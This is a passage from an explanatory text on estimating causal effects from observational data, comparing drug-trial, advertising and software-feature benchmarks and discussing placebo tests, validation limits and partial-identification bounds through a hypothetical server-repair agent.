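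Most of the results are hazard ratios. A ratio of 0.85 means the event happened at 85% of the rate in the comparison group, and a ratio of 1 means the drug made no difference. These five trials give an idea of the range.

| Trial | Treatment | Trial result | Claims, before matching | Claims, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes drug | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes drug | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
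| IMPACT | Lung disease treatment | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |
| EINSTEIN DVT | Drug for clots in deep veins | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| EINSTEIN PE | Same drug, for clots in the lungs | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Across all the trials, the correlation between the claims estimates and the trial results was 0.82. Two thirds of the claims estimates fell within the corresponding trial's 95% confidence interval, and three quarters differed from the trial result by no more than chance could explain. But the correlation depends heavily on a few trials. Removing one or two outlying pairs gave values from 0.44 to 0.86.

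The claims estimates weren't too high or too low on average, but an individual estimate could differ from the matching trial result by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Most of the drugs changed the rate of the outcome by less than a third, so an error that large could make a helpful drug look harmful. Some of this spread comes from sampling error in the trials. The two EINSTEIN trials had almost identical designs, yet one result favoured the drug and the other didn't, and both had wide confidence intervals. The claims estimates for the two trials were similar, so they were bound to match one trial less closely than the other.

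Wang and Schneeweiss later sorted the trials by how closely the claims data could reproduce their designs. The correlation was 0.93 in the 16 closest cases and 0.53 in the other 16, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.83. Some trials in the second group started treatment in hospital, where insurance claims don't record which drugs patients get. Others admitted only patients who had already responded well to one of the treatments. In a few, the benefits took years to appear, but ordinary patients stopped taking the drug long before that.

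Because of differences like these, the trial and the claims study may be measuring different effects, so it is hard to tell how much of a gap comes from confounding. In IMPACT, patients had to stop their existing maintenance treatment on entering the trial, which can temporarily worsen lung disease. The trial therefore measured the new treatment's effect in unusual circumstances. Doctors outside the trial may also have given the new treatment to sicker patients, which would make it look harmful in the claims data. Either explanation could account for a ratio of 0.85 in one study and 1.13 in the other. Wang and Schneeweiss say that design differences, confounding and chance are hard to separate. They also devised their split into close and less close cases after the fact, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.53 is weaker evidence than if they had planned the split in advance.

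Confounding is a more likely explanation for the mismatch in SAVOR-TIMI. The trial compared a diabetes drug with a placebo and found no effect on heart disease. Ordinary patients don't take placebos, so the observational study used people starting an older class of drugs, expected not to affect heart disease, as the comparison group. These drugs were much cheaper, so the people taking them were probably poorer, and insurance claims contain little information about wealth. Matching raised the ratio from 0.65 to 0.81, which still suggested a substantial benefit.

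For two of the 32 trials, the researchers finished their analysis before the trial's results were public, so they could not have steered it towards a known answer. Both predictions agreed with the trials on every measure. However, one of the trials had a confidence interval from 0.59 to 2.79, which is so wide that a prediction could easily agree with it.

The 32 trials were also easier than most to reproduce with observational data. Wang and Schneeweiss chose them because insurance claims recorded the treatments, outcomes and main confounders, and included enough patients to study. The correlation of 0.82 therefore comes from careful work on favourable cases, and estimates for other drug questions would probably agree less well with trials.

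### Facebook's advertising auctions

In the drug studies, doctors and patients chose the treatments, and researchers could guess many of their reasons. In online advertising, software decides which ads each user sees. In *Close Enough?* (2022), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer tested whether records from Facebook could reveal the effects of ads. They used 663 pairs of treatment and control groups from experiments in which Facebook withheld a campaign's ads from a random group of users. Because many campaigns tracked several outcomes, they had 1,673 effects to estimate.

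Users outside the control group saw an ad only if they visited the site and the ad won an automatic auction to be shown to them. In the typical campaign, 77% of them saw it at least once. To imitate an advertiser that hadn't run an experiment, the researchers ignored the control group and compared users who saw the ad with users who could have seen it but didn't. They adjusted for over 5,000 features of each user, including age, interests, recent activity and Facebook's prediction of how likely the user was to respond.

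Each effect is a lift, the percentage by which the ads increased an outcome among the people who saw them. The table gives the median lift from the experiments and from two observational methods, both using deep-learning models.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
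| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

An advertiser relying on the better method would typically have thought its ads were three to five times as effective as they were. For individual campaigns, that method's median error was 115 percentage points of lift for early steps, 103 for middle steps and 57 for final steps.

The better method's estimates differed from the experimental results by more than chance could explain in about three quarters of the 1,673 cases. In the drug studies, only about a quarter failed a similar test. This comparison is slightly biased against the advertising estimates, because the typical Facebook experiment had over seven million users and could detect smaller errors, but most of the errors were large.

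In about four fifths of cases, adjusting for the recorded features with double machine learning gave an estimate closer to the truth than simply comparing users who saw the ad with users who didn't. But an improved estimate can still be badly wrong, as the server agent's was after it adjusted for the temperature alarm.

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. People who spend more time online see more ads and also buy more online. The ad auctions use predictions that Facebook keeps updating, but the researchers had only each user's features from the Sunday before the campaign and the prediction from the first auction. Facebook didn't keep a full record of the information its system had at each later auction, and storing it for billions of auctions a day would be very expensive. They cite one earlier study in which the researcher built his own bidding system, recorded every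 bid, and got an observational estimate that matched an experiment.

The errors tended to be smaller when a campaign sought new customers instead of following up with people who had already shown interest, when few people would have bought without the ad, and when a larger share of users never saw it. Even in these conditions, the average error remained large.

An agent may learn more easily from a program's decisions than from a person's, since people can act on hunches that the log doesn't record, but only if the log contains everything the program used to decide. If a scheduling program had made the restart decisions using live sensor readings, and the log kept only each server's weekly averages, the agent would have the same problem as the advertisers.

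### One feature, two outcomes

Young and Dillon found an unusually clean test at Microsoft, where people got a new Windows feature in two ways. In a group of about 435,000 devices, Microsoft switched the feature on for a random 2.6%. In a second group of about 445,000, the owners of 4.5% of the devices had switched it on themselves. The two groups were otherwise very similar, unlike LaLonde's trainees and survey members. Young and Dillon don't reveal what the feature was or what the outcomes measured, so that they could publish the data.

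People who chose the feature used their devices about 40% more than people who didn't, and heavy use can itself affect performance. Devices with the feature scored 1.21 higher than the rest on a general measure of performance, but the feature's effect in the experiment was only about 0.2. Young and Dillon dropped about a third of the devices because they had no good comparison, and used a carefully tuned doubly robust method. Their estimate was 0.206 (standard error 0.056), and the experimental result for similar devices was 0.210 (standard error 0.077). With standard errors that large, such a close match was partly luck, but the method had removed nearly all of the bias.

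Less careful modelling could make the estimate badly wrong. The same doubly robust formula gave about −55 when used with the default settings of a random forest, a popular machine-learning method. Young and Dillon found that models which better predicted both the outcome and who adopted the feature also tended to give better estimates of the effect. An agent can measure predictive accuracy without an experiment, so it could use that accuracy as a guide to which estimates are likely to be better.

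For the same devices, the same methods failed on the outcome that the feature was meant to change. The experiment showed a 43% decline, but the best observational methods estimated a 54% decline, close to the raw comparison. The recorded variables barely predicted this outcome among people who had adopted the feature. Young and Dillon suspect that the standard list of device and user characteristics left out something that leads people both to adopt the feature and to have low values of this outcome.

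Another possible explanation is that the feature has a larger effect on people who go looking for it, because they may use it more than people whose computer turns it on for them. In that case, part of the 11-point gap would come from a difference in the question, as in the drug trials. The observational data can't show how much of the gap comes from each explanation.

The wrong estimate also passed the usual sensitivity test, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to reduce the effect to zero. For the targeted outcome, where the estimate was wrong, the confounder would have to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both the outcome and who adopted the feature. For general performance, where the estimate was accurate, 1.3% would be enough. The test made the accurate estimate look less reliable than the wrong one because its results mostly reflected the size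 of the effects.

Young and Dillon also calculated the effect of missing a confounder as strong as the most important one they had recorded for general performance. It would have changed the estimated decline by only about one percentage point, a small part of the actual gap. The test correctly indicated that the feature caused a large decline. But if the feature were worth adopting only when the decline was at least 50%, someone relying on the observational estimate would have made the wrong choice.

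The observational estimates also put the groups of devices in the correct order, although they were too large. In the experiment, the decline was about 46 points for the most affected group and 23 points for the least affected. The observational estimates were 56 and 41 points. An agent that only had to decide which devices should get the feature first could have used these estimates.

### What predicts a match

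The number of recorded variables is a poor guide to whether an estimate will match an experiment. Facebook's 5,000 features weren't enough, while a short list of device characteristics and usage patterns was enough for one of the two Windows outcomes. Whether the variables include the reasons for the action matters much more, and researchers can judge this only if they know how people or programs chose the action. For the server agent, a single column recording the severity that the operators saw would be more useful than thousands of sensor readings that they never looked at.

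Imbens and Xu give an example in which researchers understood the choice fairly well. An earlier study surveyed lottery players in Massachusetts to learn how winning money affects work. The size of a prize is mostly luck, but people who buy more tickets tend to win more, and some winners don't answer surveys. The researchers knew each person's earnings for six years before the win, and placebo tests on those earnings found no sign of confounding. There was no experiment to compare the result with, but it is much better supported than the job-training estimates were.

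Comparing similar alternatives also helps. Patients starting one drug tend to be more like patients starting another drug for the same condition than like people taking nothing. Young and Dillon note that earlier work on job training favoured comparison groups from the same area with detailed histories. The server agent could compare restarting with another repair that operators use for similar faults, instead of with leaving the server alone. The result would show which repair is better but not whether either is worth doing.

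Earlier outcomes can stand in for causes that nobody recorded. A man's past earnings, for example, partly reflect his health and persistence. But the evidence is mixed on whether earlier outcomes are enough to give accurate estimates. The Facebook data included up to a month of each user's earlier purchases and similar actions, and the smaller job-training survey included two years of each man's past earnings, yet the estimates from both were unreliable. The Windows data included no earlier outcomes, and one estimate still matched the experiment. In the server log, a history of how often each machine recovers would account for differences between machines but not for the severity of the current fault.

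Overlap is the easiest condition to check, and improving it made both the job-training and the Windows estimates more stable. But better overlap can't make up for a missing confounder. The estimates for the smaller job-training sample and the targeted Windows outcome were wrong even after the researchers dropped the cases without good matches.

Larger effects are easier to get roughly right. The Windows estimate for the targeted outcome was off by 11 points but had the correct sign, because the true effect was so large. The ads increased purchases by only about 5%, so the bias from even modest confounding could be larger than their effect.

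Passing a placebo test did not reliably indicate that an estimate would match the experiment. In the drug project, researchers ran these tests on 35 control outcomes whose results they could predict in advance, and 83% came out as expected. But four of the five trials where the claims estimate missed the trial result by the most standard errors had passed their placebo test. Each test could detect only confounders that also affected the control outcome.

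### From benchmarks to an agent's own problem

These success rates may not apply to an agent, because every benchmark comes from a case where someone could run an experiment. Agents most need observational data when they can't run one, and hidden confounding is probably worse in those cases because people choose more carefully when a mistake would do more harm.

Researchers could also choose which problems to study, while an agent has to work with whatever its log contains. Wang and Schneeweiss left out trials that insurance claims couldn't reproduce, which may make observational estimates look more reliable than an agent's would be. The advertising results may make them look less reliable than they are elsewhere, because ad systems deliberately pick out people who are likely to respond, and many other decisions depend on less information. Gordon and colleagues also studied only large campaigns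 by advertisers that had chosen to run experiments.

An agent that estimates the effects of many actions and chooses the one that looks best can greatly overestimate that action's effect, even if its estimates are at least as accurate overall as those in the benchmarks. The researchers in these studies avoided this problem because they decided which effect to estimate before seeing the answer. Suppose an agent compares a hundred repairs, none of which work, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best-looking repair will appear to raise recovery by about 25 points on average.

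The most relevant benchmark would come from the agent's own servers. If the owners let a coin flip decide some low-risk restarts, the agent could compare the results with its method's estimates from the operators' log for the same kinds of fault. A match would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the method also works for severe faults or other repairs. Young and Dillon, for example, used the same devices and methods to estimate one feature's effect on two outcomes, and only one of the estimates was right.

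## Why does confounding give no warning, and what can expose it?

A hidden confounder can bias an estimate without producing any of the signs that often reveal a wrong model, such as poor predictions on new data, wide error bars, disagreement with other methods, or an absurd answer. Most of these signs come from comparing the estimate with the records or with other estimates from the same records, and the confounder has affected all of them.

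### Why the usual signs stay quiet

The standard test in machine learning is to set aside part of the data, fit a model to the rest, and check its predictions on the part set aside. The server agent would pass this test, because in the held-out part of the operators' log, restarted servers again recover about 59% of the time and the others 78%. An agent that knew the true effects of acting, a recovery rate of 72.5% with a restart and 60% without, would do worse, with an average squared error of 0.232 against 0.207 for the confounded model. Someone who chose the model with the lower error would therefore get bad advice about restarts.

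Accuracy can stay high even after a model starts to guide decisions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital predicts six-month survival from how fast each tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would respond better.

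Suppose the hospital used to treat everyone, and 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast ones survived six months. If radiotherapy does nothing for patients with slow tumours and doubles survival in those with fast ones, the new policy leaves the first rate at 60% and lowers the second to 20%. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because the hospital has stopped treating the patients whom treatment helped.

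If the hospital had treated nobody before, a similar improvement in the model's ability to rank patients would have indicated benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple case with one two-valued patient feature. They also show that, in their setting, a model whose predicted rates are correct both before and after deployment is useless for decisions because it has changed nobody's outcome.

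As the log grows, confidence intervals only narrow around the wrong answer. With 20 faults, the 95% interval for the effect of restarting includes the true value of 12.5 points, but with 10,000 faults it runs from about −21 to −17 points.

Estimates that share an assumption can agree and still all be wrong. This can happen when different methods are applied to one log, as we have seen, or when one method is applied to many logs. If operators at ten data centres all reserve restarts for severe faults, restarts will look harmful at all ten.

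The remaining check is whether the estimate is plausible. An engineer would probably doubt that restarts lower the recovery rate by 19 points, but a weaker bias can produce a believable number. If the operators had restarted 60% of servers with severe faults and 40% of those with mild ones, recovery would have been 68% with a restart and 66% without. That two-point gain is believable, but it is less than a sixth of the true effect. Even the 19-point loss could be explained, since a restart might interrupt a server that was already repairing itself, and an agent that is good at thinking up explanations could find one for almost any result.

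### The self-confirming trap

The agent now takes over, stops restarting servers, and expects 78% of them to recover. Only 60% do, compared with 68.5% under the operators, because the agent also leaves alone the severe faults that operators used to treat. It lowers its estimate for leaving servers alone to 60%, but it has no new data about restarts. Its estimate for restarting is still 59%, so it keeps leaving servers alone. If it had restarted every server, 72.5% would have recovered.

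Game theorists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it for games with several players. Each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. Beliefs about moves that nobody makes can be wrong, and no player sees evidence against them. The idea also applies to a single agent in an unfamiliar environment. Once the server agent has replaced 78% with 60%, it is right about the only action it takes, and that action is best if restarts really yield 59%.

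*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009) points out that players may never leave a bad equilibrium of this kind, because acting on their mistaken belief generates no data against it. To escape, they have to experiment enough with the actions they have been avoiding.

The server agent did get one warning when recovery fell 18 points short of its prediction. It could attribute this to harder faults. But if the mix of faults hasn't changed, the agent can use the shortfall to correct its mistake. Comparing recovery with and without the operators' restarts, as when the restart tool broke, shows a 17-point gain for the servers they chose to restart. The agent can work this out without trying any restarts, provided it keeps the old log and remembers that the 59% recovery rate was for servers operators had chosen.

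In other cases, the agent gets no such clue. Suppose operators reinstall the system on only the worst 1% of servers, and 30% of those recover, although 80% of all servers would recover if every one were reinstalled. An agent that never reinstalls but otherwise copies the operators will see almost the overall recovery rate it expects.

### Placebo outcomes and actions

The agent could check complaints that arrived before the operators acted. These are a placebo outcome, like the earlier earnings in the job-training data, because a restart can't cause an earlier complaint. If users complain about 80% of severe faults and 20% of mild ones, the log will show earlier complaints for 68% of restarted servers and 32% of the others, so the two groups must have differed before any restarts.

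As in the drug studies, such a test can miss a confounder. If the operators listened for failing fans, which users can't hear, complaint rates might match even though the comparison was biased. The test can also flag a sound comparison. If complaints prompt operators to restart servers but have nothing to do with how hard a fault is to fix, complaint rates will differ, but the difference won't bias the estimate. In the earlier examples, the job-training data failed a placebo test even where the estimate was about right, and a wrong Windows estimate passed a sensitivity test.

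A test can also fail by chance. Kling, in *Null Hypothesis watch*, discusses a working paper in which the methods that find effects of teachers on pupils' achievement also find effects on pupils' height. Kling concludes that the achievement effects may also be spurious. The paper suggests that the height effects arise partly because each teacher has few pupils, so averages vary a lot by chance. An agent can distinguish chance from confounding by repeating the test on a longer log, which averages out luck but doesn't remove confounding.

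A placebo action works the other way round, by pairing the real outcome with an action that does nothing. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (Wu, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from trials of hormone therapy. Women who took their hormones as prescribed had a lower risk of death than women who didn't, even after adjustment for recorded differences. The same difference appeared between women who took a placebo as prescribed and those who didn't. The lower risk probably came from whatever made women take their pills regularly, or from something else associated with doing so.

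The server agent could use a placebo action, such as a command that only displays a server's status. If operators use it mainly on severe faults, it will seem to make recovery less likely. If they run it on nearly every server out of habit, it will seem harmless, and the agent will learn nothing about restarts. The test therefore works only if people choose the placebo action for the same reasons as the real one.

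Researchers can also use placebo tests to improve an analysis. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (Demirel, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) cites a COVID-19 vaccine study whose investigators used such tests to refine, step by step, the list of variables they adjusted for. But passing a test that guided the choice of variables is weaker evidence that the final choice is right, so it is better to keep some placebo outcomes back for a final check.

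### Comparing the log with a small trial

An experiment is a more direct check. If the owners flip a coin to decide whether to restart in each of 200 cases, the trial's estimate will have a standard error of about 6.6 points. The log's estimate of −19 is 31.5 points from the truth, nearly five standard errors, so the trial would almost certainly expose the bias. A trial of that size would miss the weaker bias that turned 12.5 into 2 about two times in three. To detect it four times in five, the owners would need about 600 cases.

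If the trial and the log agree, the agent might hope to trust the log for every kind of fault. Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data*, prove that this hope needs further assumptions. Let x stand for what the log records about a fault, including a continuous measurement such as temperature. The bias for faults of type x is

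Δ(x) = τ(x) − ω(x)

where τ(x) is the true effect of a restart and ω(x) is the effect the agent estimated from the log. A falsification test starts by assuming that Δ(x) stays within some tolerance, say 3 points, and looks for evidence against this. Failing to find any doesn't validate the log, since the trial may just have been too small. To validate it, a test must start from the opposite assumption, that the bias exceeds 3 points somewhere, and reject that. Makers of generic drugs face a similar burden when they have to show that their product works almost exactly like the original.

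According to Fawkes and colleagues' theorem, no test of the second kind works. A test that wrongly validates a bad log at most 5% of the time will also validate a perfectly good log at most 5% of the time. The proof takes any case in which the bias stays within the tolerance and adds a narrow spike in the bias. For example, restarts might do terrible damage when the temperature is between 71.30 and 71.31 degrees. A trial of 200 faults will probably include none in that band, and for a larger trial the proof can use a narrower band.

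Any falsification test has almost no power to detect some biases, however large the sample. A trial can put a lower limit on the strength of the hidden confounding, but not a useful upper limit.

This matters little if the agent needs only the average effect, because a trial on a random sample of faults measures that directly and a spike that narrow would barely change it. It also matters little if the log records only whether a fault was severe or mild, because no spike could then be narrow enough for the trial to miss. The theorem matters most when the agent uses the log to decide case by case and an action could be disastrous in a rare kind of case, such as when a restart would wipe a disk.

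One way around the theorem is to assume that the bias varies smoothly with x. Fawkes and colleagues do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions. They tested it on partly simulated data with 400 trial records, and drew the bias from the same family of functions that the method assumes. Their intervals were meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time, but did so 83% of the time. The intervals were still narrower and more accurate than those of the two rival methods.

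As the drug studies showed, a trial and an observational study may also differ because they measure different effects. *Using public clinical trial reports to evaluate observational study methods* (2020) notes that their results can point in opposite directions even when the observational method works correctly. If the owners allowed coin flips only for mild faults, the trial would show a gain of 5 points, while a well-adjusted analysis of a log covering all faults would show a gain of 12.5.

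Demirel and colleagues try to identify what causes gaps between trial and observational results. They measure the gap for each kind of patient, then check what is hard to predict where it is large. If a hidden variable influences doctors' decisions about some patients, those decisions will look erratic to anyone who has only the recorded variables. So a gap that grows where treatment is hard to predict suggests confounding. One that grows where it is hard to predict who ended up in the study suggests selection. If only the outcome is hard to predict where the gap is large, the trial and observational populations probably differ.

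The researchers applied this method to the Women's Health Initiative, in which observational data suggested that combined hormone therapy protected women from heart disease and stroke, while a trial found that it increased the risk. Many of the treated women in the observational data had started the therapy before they enrolled, so women who had a heart attack or stroke soon after starting were missing from the treated group. The method's output matched this kind of selection. When the researchers counted only women who began treatment soon after enrolling, the signs of selection shrank. When they also hid each woman's age and menopausal status, the signs of confounding rose.

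The proofs assume a particular model of how doctors decide. If the operators chose at random for some faults, those choices would be unpredictable but unbiased, which could hide confounding elsewhere.

### Comparing sites

An agent without a trial may have logs from several places. Suppose operators at three sites follow the same rules as before, but the share of severe faults is 20% at the first site, 50% at the second and 80% at the third. The logs don't record severity, so the agent sees only this:

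| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart rate | 32% | 50% | 68% |
| Recovery after a restart | 72.5% | 59% | 53% |
| Recovery without a restart | 86% | 78% | 60% |

Sites with more restarts have lower recovery in both groups. This would be odd if nothing hidden affected both restarts and recovery, because how operators decide and how servers respond are separate mechanisms with no obvious reason to vary together.

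*Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022) turns this idea into a statistical test. It assumes that the causal mechanisms vary independently of each other across environments, so dependence between them points to a hidden confounder. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) applies the same principle to treatment effects and suggests using it when researchers pool patient records from several observational studies.

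The mechanisms may depend on each other for other reasons. If managers send the operators most eager to restart machines to the sites with the oldest hardware, restart rates and recovery rates will be related even if each operator decides at random. So a positive result means either hidden confounding or dependent mechanisms. As with the earlier search for models that stay accurate across sites, a negative result is reassuring only if the mechanisms vary between sites. The agent also needs many sites, because the rates at only three can easily appear related by chance.

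### Is learning from observational data an illusion?

None of these checks can rule out bias entirely. In *The illusion of learning from observational research*, Gerber, Green and Kaplan (2004) drew the radical conclusion that observational studies may therefore deserve no weight at all.

Their argument is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a description of what someone believes before seeing the data. An experiment gives an unbiased estimate of an effect, with sampling variance σₑ². An observational study gives an estimate with variance σₒ² plus an unknown bias. If the bias has a normal prior centred on zero with variance γ², and nothing is known in advance about the effect, the best combination of the two studies gives the observational one a weight of

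σₑ² / (σₑ² + σₒ² + γ²)

For the server agent, σₑ is 6.6 points in a trial of 200 faults and σₒ is 0.9 points in a log of 10,000. The agent would give the log 98% of the weight if it were sure the log was unbiased, 63% if it thought biases of about 5 points were typical, and 5% if it thought biases of 30 points were typical. A longer log would hardly change the last figure, because it would reduce only σₒ. With a flat prior, which treats every size of bias as equally likely, γ² is infinite and the log's weight is zero. An agent with that prior and no trial would learn nothing about the effect from any number of records.

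The mathematics is correct, so critics have challenged the flat prior. Pepinsky (2018), in *Bias, Learning, and Observational Research*, describes a reply he wrote with Andrew Little, which argues that researchers do have beliefs about effects and biases, and that someone who had none would find no result surprising, however large. That seems right, but the beliefs need a basis, and that basis varies by field. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) quotes two reviews which found that observational studies in medicine did not systematically overestimate effects compared with trials, and contrasts this with the poor record of observational studies in advertising.

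In *RCTs versus Observational Research*, the political scientist Christopher Achen objects that the model is one-sided, because experiments also have an unknown bias when people apply their results elsewhere. An experiment on voter turnout in a Republican primary in Michigan may reveal little about Democrats in a general election in Louisiana. Adding a variance for this bias to σₑ² raises the weight on observational evidence. If that variance is infinite and observational studies have no bias, the same mathematics yields an "Illusion of Experimental Learning", which Achen considers just as misleading as the original.

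Achen's point matters less if the agent's owners can randomise restarts in a random sample of the faults it will handle. It matters a lot if they allow randomisation only for mild faults and the agent applies the result to severe ones.

### Calibrating with actions that do nothing

An agent that doesn't know how biased its observational data is could try to measure how large such biases usually are. Wu and colleagues work out when this succeeds. They consider one experiment and many observational studies of the same effect, each with its own bias, and prove four theorems about different ways to handle those biases.

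To see what the theorems imply, suppose the agent has logs from ten data centres, where restarts actually raise recovery by 12.5 points. The biases in the ten logs average −31.5 points with a standard deviation of 5, so the estimates from the logs average −19 points. The agent also has a trial of 200 faults, which by chance gives an estimate of only 4 points.

| Treatment of the biases | Combined estimate | Stated 95% interval |
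|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 4 | −9 to 17 |
| Assume they average zero, estimate their spread | −18 | −21 to −15 |
| Estimate their average and spread from the same studies | 4 | 1 to 7 |
| Estimate their average and spread from calibration studies | 12 | 9 to 15 |

The first row is the original illusion, in which the ten logs contribute nothing. For the second row, Wu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks towards zero as studies accumulate, provided the biases average zero. They think triangulation, which combines methods in the hope that their flaws cancel out, relies on a version of this assumption. Here the operators' biases all point the same way, so the assumption leads to high confidence in a wrong answer.

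Estimating the average bias from the same studies brings the illusion back in a worse form. Logs that average −19 fit an effect of 12.5 with an average bias of −31.5 just as well as an effect of 4 with an average bias of −23. The procedure picks the bias that makes the logs agree with the trial, then counts the adjusted logs as further evidence for the trial's result. The estimate therefore stays at 4 while the interval shrinks until it excludes the true effect.

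The last row uses calibration studies, which are observational studies of actions whose effect is already known, usually to be zero. Any effect they appear to show, apart from sampling error, is bias. The agent estimates the average bias μ and the variance γ² from these studies, subtracts μ from each ordinary observational estimate yⱼ, and combines the results with the experiment's estimate yₑ:

[ yₑ/σₑ² + Σⱼ (yⱼ − μ)/(σⱼ² + γ²) ] / [ 1/σₑ² + Σⱼ 1/(σⱼ² + γ²) ]

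The error of this estimate goes to zero as the numbers of observational and calibration studies grow. But with few calibration studies, its stated uncertainty is too small because the formula treats the estimated μ as exact. With only five, the standard error in the last row should be about 2.7 points, not 1.6.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on data from an experiment near Atlanta, in which a water utility sent about 11,700 households a letter comparing their water use with their neighbours'. Across the full sample, the letter reduced water use by 0.48 units (95% interval 0.10 to 0.86). The researchers split the households into 100 groups and kept one as a small trial. In the other 99, they reweighted the data so that the chance of getting a letter depended on household characteristics such as past water use, then left those characteristics out of the analysis. For calibration, they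 assigned an imaginary letter by the same rule.

The small trial alone gave an estimate of −1.40 (interval −4.89 to 2.08). Adding the biased studies without calibration left the estimate at −1.40 but narrowed the interval to −1.84 to −0.97, which excludes the full-sample result. With calibration, the estimate was −0.58 (interval −0.90 to −0.27).

This success depended on an assumption the researchers had built into the data, that the biases in the calibration studies come from the same population as the biases in the studies they correct. It held here because one rule assigned both the real and the fake letters. In real records, people choose harmless and consequential actions for different reasons. If the operators paid only a little attention to severity when running status checks, the average bias for those checks might be −10 points instead of −31.5. The corrected estimate for restarts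 would then be about −8, with an interval of roughly −11 to −5. Comparing the corrected logs with the trial might not reveal the mistake either, because the difference would be just under two standard errors.

More calibration studies of the same kind would only measure the wrong average more precisely. The agent needs calibration actions that people choose in the same way as the action of interest. In another example from Wu and colleagues, researchers want to know whether phone calls encourage people to vote, so they compare people who answered with similar people who got no call. People who answer the phone may be more likely to vote anyway. To measure this bias, the researchers also make calls unrelated to the election. The bias should be similar for both kinds of call, because people pick up before they know what a call is about.

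For servers, a repair whose effect has been measured in an experiment may be a better calibration action than a status check, because operators probably consider severity when choosing it, much as they do for restarts. The agent can subtract the repair's known effect from its observational estimate to find the bias. If such repairs showed an average bias of −31.5 points with a standard deviation of 5, the agent could use even a single log, correcting its estimate from −19 to 12.5 points, with an interval of about 2 to 23.

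## What can an agent conclude when the effect is not identified?

An agent with no trial, no instrument and no calibration actions can't determine the effect of restarting, but it can rule some effects out. The log shows what happened to the 500 servers that operators restarted, so the agent lacks only what a restart would have done for the other 500. It can work out the range of effects that fit the data and its assumptions, an approach economists call partial identification.

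### Bounds without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski showed how to find this range with no assumptions about how people chose their actions, in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). Of the 500 restarted servers, 295 recovered. If a restart would have failed on all the others, restarting everything would give 295 recoveries per thousand, or 29.5%. If it would have fixed all the others, restarting everything would give 795, or 79.5%. In symbols:

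P(Y = 1, A = 1) ≤ P(Y(1) = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1, A = 1) + P(A = 0)

By the same reasoning, leaving every server alone would give a recovery rate between 39% and 89%. The effect of restarting is therefore between −59.5 percentage points (29.5 − 89) and +40.5 percentage points (79.5 − 39).

The range for each action, restarting a server or leaving it alone, is as wide as the share of servers for which operators chose the other action. The two shares add up to 100%, so with two actions and a two-valued outcome, the range for the effect is always 100 percentage points wide. Without any data it would be 200 points wide, from −100 to +100.

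The range also always contains zero, because a model in which the action has no effect can fit any log. So the agent can use these bounds to reject a claim that restarts add 50 points, but never to decide whether restarts help or harm.

To narrow the range, the agent needs to know something more about servers or operators.

| What the agent adds | Effect of restarting, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −59.5 to +40.5 |
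| Operators restart the servers with worse prospects | −19 to +40.5 |
| Restarts never stop a server from recovering | 0 to +40.5 |
| The rota is a valid instrument | −42.6 to +27.4 |
| The rota is valid and restarts never do harm | +3.8 to +27.4 |
| An outage of the restart tool shows that 60% recover without restarts | −30.5 to +19.5 |
| The outage result, and restarts never do harm | +8.5 to +19.5 |

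The second and third rows make monotonicity assumptions, which fix the direction of a relationship but not its size. The second row assumes that the restarted servers would have done no better than the rest under either action. Restarting everything would then give at least 59% recovery, and restarting nothing at most 78%, so the effect of restarting is no worse than the naive estimate of −19 points. An agent can derive this bound if it knows only the direction of the bias in the operators' choices.

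The rota helps because each crew fills in part of what the other leaves unknown. The eager crew restarts 65% of servers, so the agent is missing the result of a restart for only 35% of the faults on its shifts. The cautious crew leaves 65% alone, so the agent is missing the result of no restart for only 35%. Using the crew that takes each action more often gives a range 35 points wide for each action and 70 points wide for the effect. These bounds don't require the crews to differ equally on severe and mild faults, which the earlier estimate of 12.5 points from the same rota also needed.

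### How strong would the confounder have to be?

Manski's bounds allow for operators who somehow foresee every outcome. Real operators know less, and a sensitivity analysis limits how much a hidden factor can influence their choices. Paul Rosenbaum's model compares two cases that look the same in the records, and assumes that their odds of receiving the action differ by at most a factor Γ. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, compares a case's true odds with the odds estimated from the records alone:

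1/L ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] / [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ L

Here e(x, u) is the probability of a restart given the recorded variables x and the hidden factor u, and e(x) is the probability given x alone. If L is 1, there is no hidden confounding. As Kallus and Zhou (2018) note in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, the same number means different things in the two models. The operators restart for 80% of severe faults and 20% of mild ones, which are odds of 4 and 1/4. The odds are 1 in the log, which doesn't record severity. Severity is therefore a confounder of strength 4 in Tan's model, which compares the odds at each severity with the log's odds, and 16 in Rosenbaum's, which compares the odds at the two severities with each other.

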